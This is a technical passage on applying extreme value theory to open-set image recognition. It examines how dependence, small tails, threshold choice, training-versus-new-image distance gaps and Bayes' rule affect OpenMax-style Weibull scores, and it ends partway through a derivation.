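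Dependence also reduces the effective size of real blocks. A block of 50 distances with θ = 0.25 behaves like a block of 12 or 13 independent distances, so the distribution of its maximum is farther from the extreme value limit. In EAGLE, neighbouring patches probably resemble each other, but if that is the only dependence, the fitted location and scale can account for θ.

Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ. Leadbetter and colleagues give a sequence with uniform terms in which each term is half the previous one plus independent noise. Neighbouring terms have a correlation of 0.5, and θ is 0.5. A Gaussian sequence built the same way has the same correlation but θ = 1, as Herrmann and colleagues' results show. Such a Gaussian sequence has θ = 1 at any correlation between −1 and 1, because the chance that a neighbour of an extreme value is equally extreme tends to zero as the value becomes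 more extreme.

For near-duplicates, that limit is much too optimistic. Suppose the distances of an image and its near-duplicate are jointly normal with correlation 0.95. If one is in the top 2%, the other is too with probability about 0.70. Even for the top one in a million, the probability is 0.43. In a tail of 20, each such pair counts as little more than one observation. A user can get a rough idea of the problem by looking at the 20 images and counting how many are really different.

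### Distances that share a point

Each fit of the Extreme Value Machine or the GPD classifier uses distances measured from a single point. Because that point is fixed, the distances are independent of each other if the other points are.

Distances between all pairs in a sample are harder, because n points give n(n − 1)/2 distances and each point appears in n − 1 of them. Silverman and Brown studied the smallest of these distances in 1978, and Kanagawa, Mochizuki and Tanaka (1992), in *Limit Theorems for the Minimum Interpoint Distance between Any Pair*, prove the limit in a more general form. For independent points in p dimensions whose density f has a finite integral ∫f²,

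P(smallest distance > r) ≈ exp(−½·n²·V·r^p·∫f²),

where V is again the volume of the unit ball. This is a Weibull distribution with shape p. It is also what n²/2 independent distances would give, if each had a probability of V·r^p·∫f² of being at most r. The overlap between pairs drops out because very short distances are so rare. The expected number of pairs within r of each other stays fixed if r^p shrinks like 1/n². For a bounded density, the expected number of triples in which one point is that close to two others is then of order n³/n⁴ = 1/n, which tends to zero.

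The result extends beyond the smallest distance. In *Limit Theorems for a Triangular Scheme of U-Statistics*, Jammalamadaka and Janson (1986) derive Poisson limits for statistics based on small distances between points. In *Poisson Limits for Pairwise and Area Interaction Point Processes*, Jammalamadaka and Penrose obtain a Poisson limit for the whole collection of rescaled distances in the plane, even when nearby points attract or repel each other in certain ways.

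The same formula gives the extremal index θ for a list of nearest-neighbour distances, like the one the GEV classifier uses. Each point has a neighbour within r with probability about n·V·r^p·∫f², so n independent such distances would give an exponent of −n²·V·r^p·∫f². The true exponent is half as large because the two closest points are each other's nearest neighbours, so their distance appears twice in the list. Therefore θ = 0.5 for the smallest values. This argument does not give θ for the largest nearest-neighbour distances.

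The Poisson results require points that are independent or interact in a specific way, and near-duplicates strongly violate this requirement. The smallest distances in the sample are then between duplicates, so they reflect how the dataset was assembled rather than the density of the class. A sharp spike in the density can also change the limit. In one dimension, Kanagawa and colleagues find a different limit when the density grows like x^(μ−1) near zero with μ below ½, because the closest pairs then all lie near the spike.

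### Which dependence changes the fit

The effect on a fit depends mainly on whether the dependence is local and whether the fitted values and new inputs share the same factor.

| Source of dependence | Form of the limit | Consequence for the fit |
|---|---|---|
| One factor shared by the whole class | Can change over repeated samples, but not once the factor is fixed | Harmless if new inputs share the factor |
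| A factor that differs between fitted values, such as lighting in EAGLE | Usually changes to a mixture | The fitted family may be wrong |
| Class mean from the same examples | Unchanged for Gaussian features, can change for a class with a sharp edge | Training distances slightly too short, but easy to correct |
| Near-duplicates and crops, in a fit to large distances | Same shape ξ if θ > 0 | Fewer independent values in the tail |
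| Clusters with independent membership | Follows the mixed distribution | The widest cluster dominates the tail |
| Distances from one fixed point | Unchanged | Harmless |
| Smallest distances among all pairs | Unchanged if ∫f² is finite | Harmless without near-duplicates |

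## How much can a tail of twenty distances determine?

Near-duplicates can reduce the information in a tail of 20 distances to that of five independent ones, but even 20 independent distances leave considerable uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A low threshold (a large tail) biases the fit by including data that the limiting distribution does not describe, while a high one leaves few values and makes the estimated parameters noisy.

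### Sampling error under a correct model

Suppose the model is exactly right, so that the 20 exceedances are independent draws from a Weibull distribution with a known origin. *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters* (Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal, 2025) gives large-sample formulas for the standard errors of the maximum-likelihood estimates. With n fitted values, the standard error of the shape κ is 0.78κ/√n, which is 17% of κ when n is 20. The standard error of the scale λ is 1.05λ/(κ√n), which is 24% of λ when n is 20 and κ is 1. The true spread of the estimates at this sample size is somewhat wider than these formulas give.

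The estimated shape is also too high on average, by about 1.38κ/n, or 7% for twenty distances. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) describes an alternative to maximum likelihood that typically reduces this bias. The bias in the estimated scale is negligible even in small samples, according to *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias* (2022).

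The standard error of the generalized Pareto shape ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 exceedances when ξ is near zero. An estimate of exactly zero then has a 95% interval of about −0.44 to 0.44. This interval includes both tails with a finite endpoint (ξ < 0) and power-law tails (ξ > 0), so the fit can't show whether the tail is bounded or heavy. The next table gives the chance of a larger exceedance under three shapes from this interval, with the mean exceedance held at 1.

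| Exceedance | ξ = −0.44 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |

Under the first shape, no exceedance can be larger than 3.3. Even this interval is only rough. Belzile and Davison (2026) warn in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the normal approximation behind it can be poor in small samples and that the estimates can have a large bias.

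### The score of one distant input

To see what these errors do to a score, write the Weibull value at an exceedance y as W = 1 − exp(−H), with H = (y/λ)^κ. The errors in κ and λ are correlated, and together they give log H a standard error of about

√{[0.61(log H)² − 0.51 log H + 1.11]/n}.

The table below applies this to three inputs, assuming that the true exceedances are exponential and the threshold is the origin. The last column is the share of the top-ranked class's activation that OpenMax removes with α = 10.

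| Share of the tail that lies farther out | True W | 95% range of the fitted W | Activation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.69 | 31% to 62% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.993 | 76% to 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.970 to 0.999999 | 87% to 90% |

For the most distant input, the sampling error hardly affects OpenMax's output, even though the fitted 1 − W could be anywhere from 3% to about one in a million. The output is least certain for inputs in the middle of the tail, which are also the ones OpenMax could either accept or reject.

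The position of the threshold adds a further error when W is converted into a statement about the whole class. If the threshold is the 21st largest of 1,000 distances, the share of the whole class beyond it could plausibly be anything from 1.3% to 3.1%.

### What a larger tail brings in

The obvious remedy is to use more distances. The class with two independent Gaussian features shows the drawback, because its limit is known to be ξ = 0. For three tail sizes out of 1,000 distances, the table gives the generalized Pareto that matches the tail's true mean and variance, and the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of its shape.

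| Tail size | ξ of the matching fit | Standard error of ξ | Fitted endpoint | Class members beyond the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 6.7 | 1 in 4 billion |
| 100 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 5.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 500 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 1 in 2,100 |

With half of the class in the tail, the estimated shape is precise but wrong, and the fit rules out distances that some class members have. With 20 distances, the noise is more than twice the bias. When both errors are counted, the estimate from a tail of 100 distances is closest to the limiting shape in this example.

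Belzile and Davison's simulations suggest the same conclusion. Because they knew the true distributions, they could find the threshold that gave the best estimate of the value exceeded by one observation in a thousand. That threshold usually left between 10% and 13% of the sample in the tail, which would be 100 to 130 distances for a class with 1,000 images. However, the simulations covered various sample sizes and distributions, and none of the distributions came from a network.

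A fixed tail size also has a drawback as datasets grow. With η = 20, extra images push the threshold further out and so reduce the bias, but the parameter estimates stay as noisy as before. With a fixed proportion, the noise shrinks but the bias stays. In theory, the tail should grow, but more slowly than the sample, so that both shrink. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 or so exceedances whatever the sample size, so OpenMax's tail size is right at the minimum.

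### How slowly the limit arrives

The bias in the table shrinks slowly because the distribution approaches its limit slowly. The classic result is for normal draws, which are a fair model for distances in a class with many independent Gaussian features. Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, proved that the distribution of the largest of n normal draws differs from the Gumbel by an amount proportional to 1/log n, even with the best rescaling. Ma and Tian (2025) restate this as a lower and an upper bound, with the upper bound at most 3/log n for large n. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, reduced the upper bound to 1/log n by rescaling differently.

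These bounds are loose for a sample the size of an ImageNet class. At n = 1,000 they are 0.43 and 0.14, while the largest actual error with Hall's rescaling is about 0.05. But halving that error takes about a million draws. For exponential draws, the error shrinks like 1/n, a result that *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution* credits to Hall and Wellner. At n = 1,000 it is only about 0.0003. So 1,000 images may be more than enough or far too few, depending on the shape of the tail, which the user doesn't know.

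A penultimate approximation does better by keeping the form of the limit distribution but letting its shape depend on the threshold. The shape at a threshold u is the slope of 1/h at u, where h is the hazard rate of the distances. In the class with two Gaussian features, h(r) = r, so the shape is −1/u². It is −0.13 at the distance exceeded by 2% of the class and still −0.04 at the distance exceeded by one member in a million. If a distance exceeds the first threshold, the penultimate approximation gives a 0.031 chance that it does so by more than 1. The true chance is 0.037, and the exponential limit gives 0.061. For the maximum of n normal variables, approximations of this kind reduce the error to the order of 1/(log n)².

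This also explains why a fit to Gaussian data typically gives a negative ξ even though the data have no upper bound. A negative estimate from network distances is therefore weak evidence that the distances are bounded.

Piterbarg and Rodionov (2021), in *Certain modern developments in stochastic extreme value theory*, call the logarithmic rate "often insufficient in applications". They describe "accompanying laws", approximations that change with n and whose error shrinks roughly like (log n)²/n, but writing one down requires already knowing the tail of the distribution. Belzile and Davison are less worried about slow convergence. They think that in practice the fitted generalized Pareto only has to extrapolate usefully to the levels an application needs. This is a fair defence for OpenMax, which only has to tell fairly distant inputs from very distant ones.

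### Published tail sizes

Bendale and Boult chose a tail of 20 by repeatedly tuning on a small held-out set. They suggest choosing the tail size, α and the rejection threshold ε together, using a grid search that maximises the F-measure on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes. The meta-recognition study by Scheirer and colleagues used larger tails, and also judged them by how well the method predicted recognition errors. The last column below shows how precisely a tail of each size could determine a generalized Pareto shape parameter near zero if all the tail's values were independent exceedances.

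| Method and data | Tail size | Share of the distances or scores | Standard error of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax, ImageNet classes of about 1,000 to 1,300 images | 20 | about 2% | 0.22 |
| Meta-recognition, face and fingerprint scores (BSSR1) | 75 | 14.5% | 0.12 |
| Meta-recognition, a third face algorithm | 200 | 17% | 0.07 |
| Meta-recognition, object recognition | 25 to 200 | 5% to 40% | 0.20 to 0.07 |
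| Meta-recognition, image retrieval | 25 | 50% | 0.20 |

The image retrieval tests have the drawbacks of both choices, since they use few values and half of those lie outside any reasonable tail. Scheirer and colleagues report that the best tail size grows with the number of classes in the gallery. In theory, the tail should also grow with the number of scores, but its share of them should fall. Between the first two meta-recognition rows, the number of scores rises from 517 to about 1,200 and the tail's share rises slightly, though the rows cover different algorithms and different data.

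The drop in OpenMax's F-measure beyond a tail of 20 can be explained without reference to the quality of the fit. If the curve starts at the threshold and a class has 1,000 training images, a tail of 20 gives a positive W to 2% of them, and a tail of 100 gives a positive W to 10%. Tail size then mainly controls how readily the method rejects images. This agrees with Bendale and Boult's finding that OpenMax rejected more unknown images, and more known ones, with larger tails.

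Recognition performance can depend very little on the fit. *MetaMax*, a later method, fits a Weibull for each class to the highest activations of non-matching examples instead of to distances. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, its F-measure stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114 for tail sizes from 2 to 30, and its AUROC was 0.939 throughout. Two values are too few to estimate a shape and a scale reliably, so the performance must come from something other than an accurate fit.

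Tuning the tail by performance is still legitimate. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) argues that a model's main purpose should guide the choice of threshold, and OpenMax is built for recognition.

### Diagnostics for a threshold

Statisticians usually start with plots, such as the mean-excess plot, which shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which the values above v exceed it. If the exceedances follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so it falls for a bounded tail, stays level for an exponential one and rises for a power law. The user looks for the threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. This is hard to judge with 20 distances because the averages at high thresholds are so noisy. For exponential exceedances, an average over the five largest distances has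 a standard error of about 45% of the mean.

A parameter-stability plot shows the estimated ξ for a range of thresholds. If the model holds above one of them, the estimates should stay level from there on, apart from noise. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they tend to agree even when they are all wrong. The plot also doesn't show whether the model fits, so Belzile and Davison recommend also checking the upper tail. One such check is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted exceedances against the values predicted by the fitted distribution. One can estimate how far the points may stray from a straight line by chance by simulating samples from the fitted distribution and refitting the model to each.

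Inspecting diagnostic plots for 1,000 ImageNet classes would be tedious. In *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016) object that graphical diagnosis is subjective and cannot be automated. They instead run a series of tests over ordered thresholds with a stopping rule. Murphy and colleagues automate the choice differently and include uncertainty about the threshold in their estimates of high quantiles.

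Automatic methods for choosing the threshold can disagree widely. Belzile and Davison applied more than a dozen likelihood-based methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The selected tails ranged from 34 to 663 values, and the estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimates of the rainfall level reached once in 100 years differed much less, from 108 to 125 millimetres. They conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because the bulk of a distribution changes gradually into its tail.

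Passing a formal test is weak evidence about the shape of a tail of 20 values, because such a small sample is compatible with very different tails. A test of ξ = 0 at the 5% level rejects only if the estimate is beyond about ±0.44. By the same normal approximation as before, it would reject in about 5% of samples if the true shape were −0.09, no more often than if it were zero. It would detect a shape of 0.25 about one time in four, and one of 0.5 a little more than half the time. Estimating ξ precisely enough to distinguish −0.09 from zero would take about 400 exceedances, or 20,000 images per class if the tail is 2% of the data.

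Pooling data across the many classes offers a way around this. Belzile and Davison suggest that joint tests or smoothing could combine information across many series of data. In OpenMax, each class could keep its own scale while all 1,000 share one shape, estimated from 20,000 exceedances with a standard error of about 0.007. With the shape fixed at its true value, the 95% range of 1 − W for the input that only 0.1% of the tail exceeds would run from about 1% to 1 in 45,000, instead of from 3% to one in a million. This only works if the classes have similar tails, which the pooled data could also be used to test.

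## What happens when the distances come from the network's own training data?

Pooling classes makes a fit more precise, but it doesn't correct for unrepresentative distances. OpenMax fits its curves to distances from the network's own training images, then applies them to new images. Training adjusts the weights until the network scores the right class highly on each training image, which tends to draw images of the same class together in the feature space. A new image of that class had no influence on the weights, so it usually lands farther from the class mean.

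Treating the network as fixed resolves other forms of dependence, but not the dependence of the weights on the training images. Once the weights are fixed, the distances of new images in a class are independent draws from one distribution. The training distances follow a different distribution, because the weights depend on those images. This difference can't be detected from the training distances alone. They are exchangeable with one another, so a curve fitted to half of them should suit the other half. A test on the distances that Bendale and Boult released could therefore show whether a Weibull fits the distances of training images, but not whether the fitted curve suits those of new images.

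The problem disappears if the network was pretrained entirely on other data and receives no further training on the known classes.

### Training distances that are 20% too short

If new images of a class satisfy P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2) and training distances are 0.8 times as large, then the share of training images beyond r is p = exp(−r²/(2 · 0.64)), and the share of new images beyond r is p^0.64. With p = 0.02, this gives 0.082, so about 8% of new images exceed a threshold that 2% of training images exceed.

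The next table assumes that the fitted curve starts at this threshold and describes the training tail perfectly.

| Fitted W | Training images farther out | New images farther out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8.2% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5.2% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 49 |

The error grows with distance, and a larger training sample would not reduce it. Rescaling does not change the shape ξ, so ξ is the same for both sets of distances and even a perfect estimate of it would not reveal the problem.

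In high dimensions, a much smaller contraction has the same effect. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features, distances vary by only about 2% around their average. If training distances are 1% too short, 5.6% of new images exceed the threshold that 2% of training images exceed. If they are 5% too short, about 60% do.

Bendale and Boult mention a simpler rule than OpenMax, a cutoff that leaves 90% of the training data with almost no chance of rejection. In the two-dimensional example, 23% of new images exceed a distance that only 10% of training images exceed. Bendale and Boult decided against the rule because the right cutoff depends on the unknown classes, not because of this difference.

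### Neural collapse on training and test images

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented an extreme form of this contraction. They trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image datasets, and continued training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. As training continued, the spread of last-layer features within each class shrank relative to the spread between the class means. Papyan and colleagues call this and three related patterns neural collapse. At full collapse, all training images of a class have the same features and therefore the same activation vector. Every distance from the class mean is then zero, so OpenMax has no tail to fit.

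Networks in practical use usually stop well short of complete collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 10⁻⁴ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. The paper adds that early stopping also limits collapse. But *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the contraction begins before collapse is complete, and even a partial contraction can make distances for training data differ from those for new data.

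Papyan and colleagues measured the within-class spread on training images only. On test images, they checked how often the network's choice differed from the class with the nearest mean, and found that the disagreement tended to zero. This supports using class means for classification, which only requires comparing distances, but rejecting an input requires knowing how large a distance is normal for a new image.

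In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured within-class variance on both training and test images. They trained several architectures on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The test variance did not become negligible in any setting, and it stayed well above the training variance. The training variance did not always vanish either, for example with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

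These figures probably understate the gap for OpenMax. Hui and colleagues measured the spread of test images around their own mean, whereas OpenMax measures distances from the training mean. The test images' average squared distance from the training mean is larger than that from their own mean by the squared distance between the two means.

Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test variance fell and the training variance rose, so the gap between them narrowed. They point out that networks trained for less than one pass over their data show no collapse on the training set. The gap should be small for such networks, since they train on each image at most once.

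More recently, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) described when the spread of new images shrinks too. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* proves a bound on the difference between the within-class variances of new and training images, after scaling the features to a maximum length of 1. For n training images in a class, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, with a factor that depends on the size of the weights. This is somewhat reassuring for large classes, but a rejection threshold depends on the ratio of the variances, not their difference. Variances of 0.0001 and 0.01 differ by less than 0.01, yet the corresponding distances differ by a factor of ten.

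Sakamoto and Sato's experiment on MNIST shows both effects. They started a small network with unusually large weights, which delays accuracy on new images. At first, the network separated the training images while new images of the same class remained widely scattered. After 100,000 steps, the training images had collapsed to single points, but the new images had contracted only partly. Accuracy was 100% on training images and 88% on new images. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the collapse happen sooner. The difference in scatter between training and new images therefore depends on the training settings and on when training stops, so a correction estimated for one network may not suit another.

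### Distance multipliers in OpenMax experiments

Some users of OpenMax already correct for training distances that are too short. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) used VAST, a software package from OpenMax's developers that multiplies the training distances by a constant before fitting the Weibull distribution. They write that these distances "need to be raised" to fit the validation and test data.

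They tested three selections of ImageNet classes with three training methods each. The best multiplier was between 1.5 and 2.3 in all nine cases. These multipliers apply to cosine distances, which grow with the square of the angle when angles are small, so using them is equivalent to multiplying the angles by 1.2 to 1.5. Training distances that are 20% too short would need a multiplier of 1.56 on this scale, near the lower end of the range.

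The multipliers are not measurements of the gap, though. Bisgin and colleagues tried only 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, so they never tested unchanged distances. They also chose the values that gave the best recognition performance, not the best match between the distributions. And the selected tails contained 250 to 1,000 distances per class, a large part or nearly all of each class. With such a tail, W is above zero even for ordinary class members, and a multiplier may simply compensate for that. They also report that they saw little overfitting in their validation metrics, but a network can classify new images well even if those images lie farther from the class mean than the training images.

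van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, repeated the search with five training methods, again starting at 1.5. In 9 of 15 ImageNet cases, the best multiplier was 2.3, the highest they tried. In seven cases the best tail size was 10, so there the multiplier cannot be compensating for an oversized tail. But a small tail combined with a large multiplier sets W to zero for almost every known input, and OpenMax then hardly changes the softmax output. In all seven cases, OpenMax came within 0.3 percentage points of plain softmax on a measure that combines correct classification with the rejection of unknown images. The search may have found that the best correction was almost none.

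Results for the Extreme Value Machine also suggest that training distorts the distances, but in the opposite direction. This method fits distances between classes, which training pushes apart, so its distances should be too long rather than too short. Bisgin and colleagues found that they had to reduce them. The best multiplier was below the original method's 0.5 in six of nine cases, and this time the search included values up to 1.

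An easy, direct test would use the curves fitted to training images to count how many held-out images of each class lie beyond the distance that 2% of its training images exceed. Neither group reports this count. With 50 held-out images in a class, the expected number is one if the distributions agree and four if the true share is 8%. A single class is weak evidence, since four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time even if the distributions agreed. Over 1,000 classes, however, the expected totals are 1,000 and about 4,000.

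### Keeping only the correctly classified images

OpenMax also discards training images that the network misclassified. Bendale and Boult do this so that each curve describes images for which the network ranks that class first. This second selection removes distant images more often than typical ones.

Suppose a class has two independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the network assigns an image to a rival class whenever the first feature exceeds 1.5. The network then misclassifies 7% of the class overall, but about a third of the 2% of images farthest from the mean. Of the correctly classified images, 2% lie more than 2.67 from the mean, compared with 2.8% of the whole class. Leaving out the misclassified images therefore matters here, but much less than a 20% contraction of the training distances.

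The selection also affects training images differently from new ones. A network that has fitted its training set classifies nearly all of it correctly, including odd images it would have misclassified had they been new, so the fit includes almost every training image. The network classifies a smaller share of new images correctly. In the ImageNet experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, networks with ordinary training misclassified between 14% and 26% of test images from known classes.

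OpenMax compares these misclassified images with the mean of the wrong class, and the fitted curve does not describe their distances. This may do little harm, because rejecting an image that the network would have misclassified is often welcome, and the correct classification rate that Bisgin and colleagues use does not penalise such rejections. But the mismatch matters if someone interprets W as a statement about all known inputs. It also affects lower-ranked classes, because OpenMax applies the same curves to the top ten classes, although an input belongs to at most one of them. Bendale and Boult suggest calibrating each rank separately as a possible extension.

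### What held-out data repairs

The simplest remedy is to keep the class means from the training images but fit the curves to the distances of held-out images. Given the network and the means, these distances are independent draws from the same distribution as the distances of new images, provided both sets of images come from the same source. They also no longer depend on each other through the class mean, so only the usual errors of a tail fit remain.

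The user still has to decide which held-out images to include. Using only correctly classified images gives a curve for new inputs that the network will classify correctly. Using every known image that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, gives a curve for all known inputs with that prediction. The second choice is closer to test conditions, when the user knows the predicted class but not whether it is right.

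Bisgin and colleagues already had held-out images for their experiments. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022), which defines their class selections, sets aside part of ImageNet's original training images for validation. Bisgin and colleagues used the validation images to choose the tail size and multiplier, but still fitted the curves to training images. Van den Bergh and colleagues did the same in their later experiments, as well as in their versions of PostMax and GHOST, a newer method that fits Gaussian distributions to the features of each class.

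A tail fit can work well with independent data, as in this example from outside open set recognition. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, trained a network to approximate the prices of American put options, contracts that give the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each, independently of the training data, and fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the 270 largest errors in each set. The estimated probability of an error above a third of a cent averaged 0.26%, compared with a true value of 0.25%.

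That agreement is a weak test of the fitted distribution, because the level is so close to the threshold that counting errors would give nearly the same answer. The estimates also remained accurate up to the level that only 0.01% of errors exceed, or about ten errors in each test set, which is a more informative result. Beyond that level, they became unreliable because the upper endpoint was too uncertain. Junike and Oesting also restricted the test contracts to a slightly smaller range than the training contracts, since such models often perform poorly near the edge of their training range.

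### The cost for rare classes

Junike and Oesting could generate as many test cases as they wanted, but an image classifier has a fixed supply of labelled images. If a fifth of a 1,300-image class is held out, the most distant 2% of those 260 images are only five. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.45, twice the value for a tail of 20. Getting 20 distances from the top 2% would require holding out 1,000 images and training on the other 300. A class with 100 images is too small to provide a useful tail.

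Rare classes probably also have the largest gap between training and held-out distances. Hui and colleagues varied the size of the whole training set rather than of single classes, but their result suggests that a class with few images has an especially tight training cluster and especially scattered new images. Fitting to training data is therefore likely to be most misleading for rare classes, for which held-out data is also hardest to find.

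Cross-fitting avoids permanently holding out any images from training. It involves training five networks, each without a different fifth of the data, and measuring each image's distance with the network that was not trained on it. This requires five extra training runs, and the distances come from five networks trained on less data rather than from the one in use.

Another option is to keep the training distances and use held-out images from all classes to estimate a common multiplier. This needs far fewer images, but it assumes that new distances are distributed like the training distances multiplied by a constant. Suppose instead that 90% of new images behave like training images and the other 10% have distances twice as large. If the training distances satisfy P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2), the median needs a multiplier of 1.05, the distance that 2% of images exceed needs 1.31, and the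 distance that 0.1% exceed needs 1.63. The multiplier would have to come from the tail, where a single class has few held-out images.

Pooling the tails across classes, which is also possible with training distances, is more flexible. With 50 held-out images from each of 1,000 classes, and every distance divided by a typical distance for its class, the largest 2% give 1,000 exceedances. The pooled curve would describe the classes as a group, but a rare class with an unusually large gap between its training and new-image distances would contribute too few images to change the curve, and its new images would still be rejected too often.

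## Is the fitted score a calibrated probability?

Even a curve fitted to held-out images describes only the known classes, but the chance that an input is unknown also depends on the unknown inputs. Papers on these methods often call the score a probability without specifying the event, and the word could refer to any of three quantities. The table gives their values at a distance d in the middle of a tail fitted to 20 out of 1,000 distances.

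| Quantity | Formula | Value at d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fitted tail closer than d | W(d) | 0.5 |
| Chance that a member of the class lies beyond d | (η/n)(1 − W(d)) | 0.01 |
| Chance that an input beyond d is unknown | Bayes' rule | 0.36 or 0.87 in the examples below |

W(d) depends on how the curve is fitted, although the share of the class beyond d does not. At the same distance, an accurate fit to the 10 largest distances would give a W of 0, a fit to the 100 largest 0.9, and a fit to the 500 largest 0.98. The input's probability of being unknown is the same in all three cases, so W can't equal that probability at every tail size.

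Statisticians who use extreme value theory for anomaly detection usually want the share of the class. Engelke and colleagues describe the general approach as flagging a point that lies in a region of very low probability under the training distribution, and using the theory to quantify that probability. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe their fault detector as estimating the probability that a sample belongs to the unknown category, but they compute W.

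### Bayes' rule for distant inputs

Take the inputs that a network assigns to one class. Let π be the share of them that is unknown, q the share of the unknowns that lies beyond d, and p the share of the known inputs that does. Then

P(unknown, given a distance beyond d) = πq / (πq + (1 − π)p).

With p = 0.01 and 10% unknowns, the probability that an input beyond d is unknown is 0.06/0.069 = 0.87 if 60% of the unknowns lie beyond d. If only 5% of them do, because the unknown classes resemble the known one, the probability is 0.005/0.014 = 0.36. The fitted curve is the same in both cases. Without an assumption about where the unknowns lie, the probability could be anywhere from 0, if none lie beyond d, to 0.92, if all do.

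The share of unknowns matters as much. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the probability of 0.87 drops to 0.38 and the probability of 0.36 drops to 0.05. Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 known images, 15,000 images from unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images, so 37.5% of the test set should have been rejected. At that share, the two probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.75.

Real rejection rates vary about as widely as in this example. In *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019) trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and fitted Weibull curves to the largest 5% of distances in each class. They chose the rejection threshold so that about 95% of held-out clothing pictures passed. The standard classifier then rejected 31% of photographed house numbers and 78% of spectrograms of spoken digits. If 10%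 of inputs were unknown, a rejected input would be unknown with probability 0.41 for house numbers and 0.64 for spectrograms. A second model, which also learned to generate the images, rejected between 88% and 93% of each of the six unknown datasets. At the same share of unknowns, its probabilities would be between 0.66 and 0.68, so the probability depends much less on the kind of unknown when the detector is good. It still depends on the share of unknowns, and would fall to between 0.15 and 0.16 if only 1% of inputs were unknown.

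Mundt and colleagues call W an "outlier probability" and its threshold a "prior". But the prior in Bayes' rule is the share π, and the threshold contains no information about π.

### Inputs at a given score

Calibration concerns inputs with a particular score, not all inputs beyond it. Suppose the distances for a known class satisfy P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2), and the fitted curve matches the largest 2% of them perfectly. Suppose also that the distances for unknown inputs follow the same distribution, stretched by a constant factor. A factor of 3 puts 60% of the unknowns beyond the distance d from the previous example, and a factor of 1.24 puts 5% there. The table gives the true probability that an input is unknown at each score.

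| W | 10% unknown, factor 3 | 10% unknown, factor 1.24 | 1% unknown, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

In the first case, W approximates the probability tolerably well from 0.5 upwards. Someone who tested the method only on such a mixture could reasonably report that the score behaves like a probability. In the other two cases, an input with a score of 0.95 is more likely to be known than unknown.

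If W is an accurate percentile of the known class's tail, it cannot also be a calibrated probability of "unknown" over its whole range, whatever the mix of inputs. Suppose there are 900 known and 100 unknown inputs, and 18 of the known ones fall in the tail. If the curve fits, the W values of those 18 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For W to be calibrated as well, there must be W/(1 − W) unknowns for every known input at each score. That requires about 25 unknowns with scores below 0.9, 40 between 0.9 and 0.99, and 41 between 0.99 and 0.999, which is already more than 100. Each further nine in the score would require about 41 more, so no finite number of unknowns is enough.

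### From W to the OpenMax output

OpenMax uses W to shift activation from the top classes to "unknown" before softmax, rather than reporting W directly. This adjustment could in principle turn a percentile into a better probability, but it does not account for the share of unknowns or their distances.

To see what it does, suppose the top class has activation v, all others have activation 0, and OpenMax revises the top ten. The top class keeps v(1 − 0.9W) and "unknown" receives 0.9Wv, so softmax gives

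P(unknown)/P(top class) = exp(v(1.8W − 1)).

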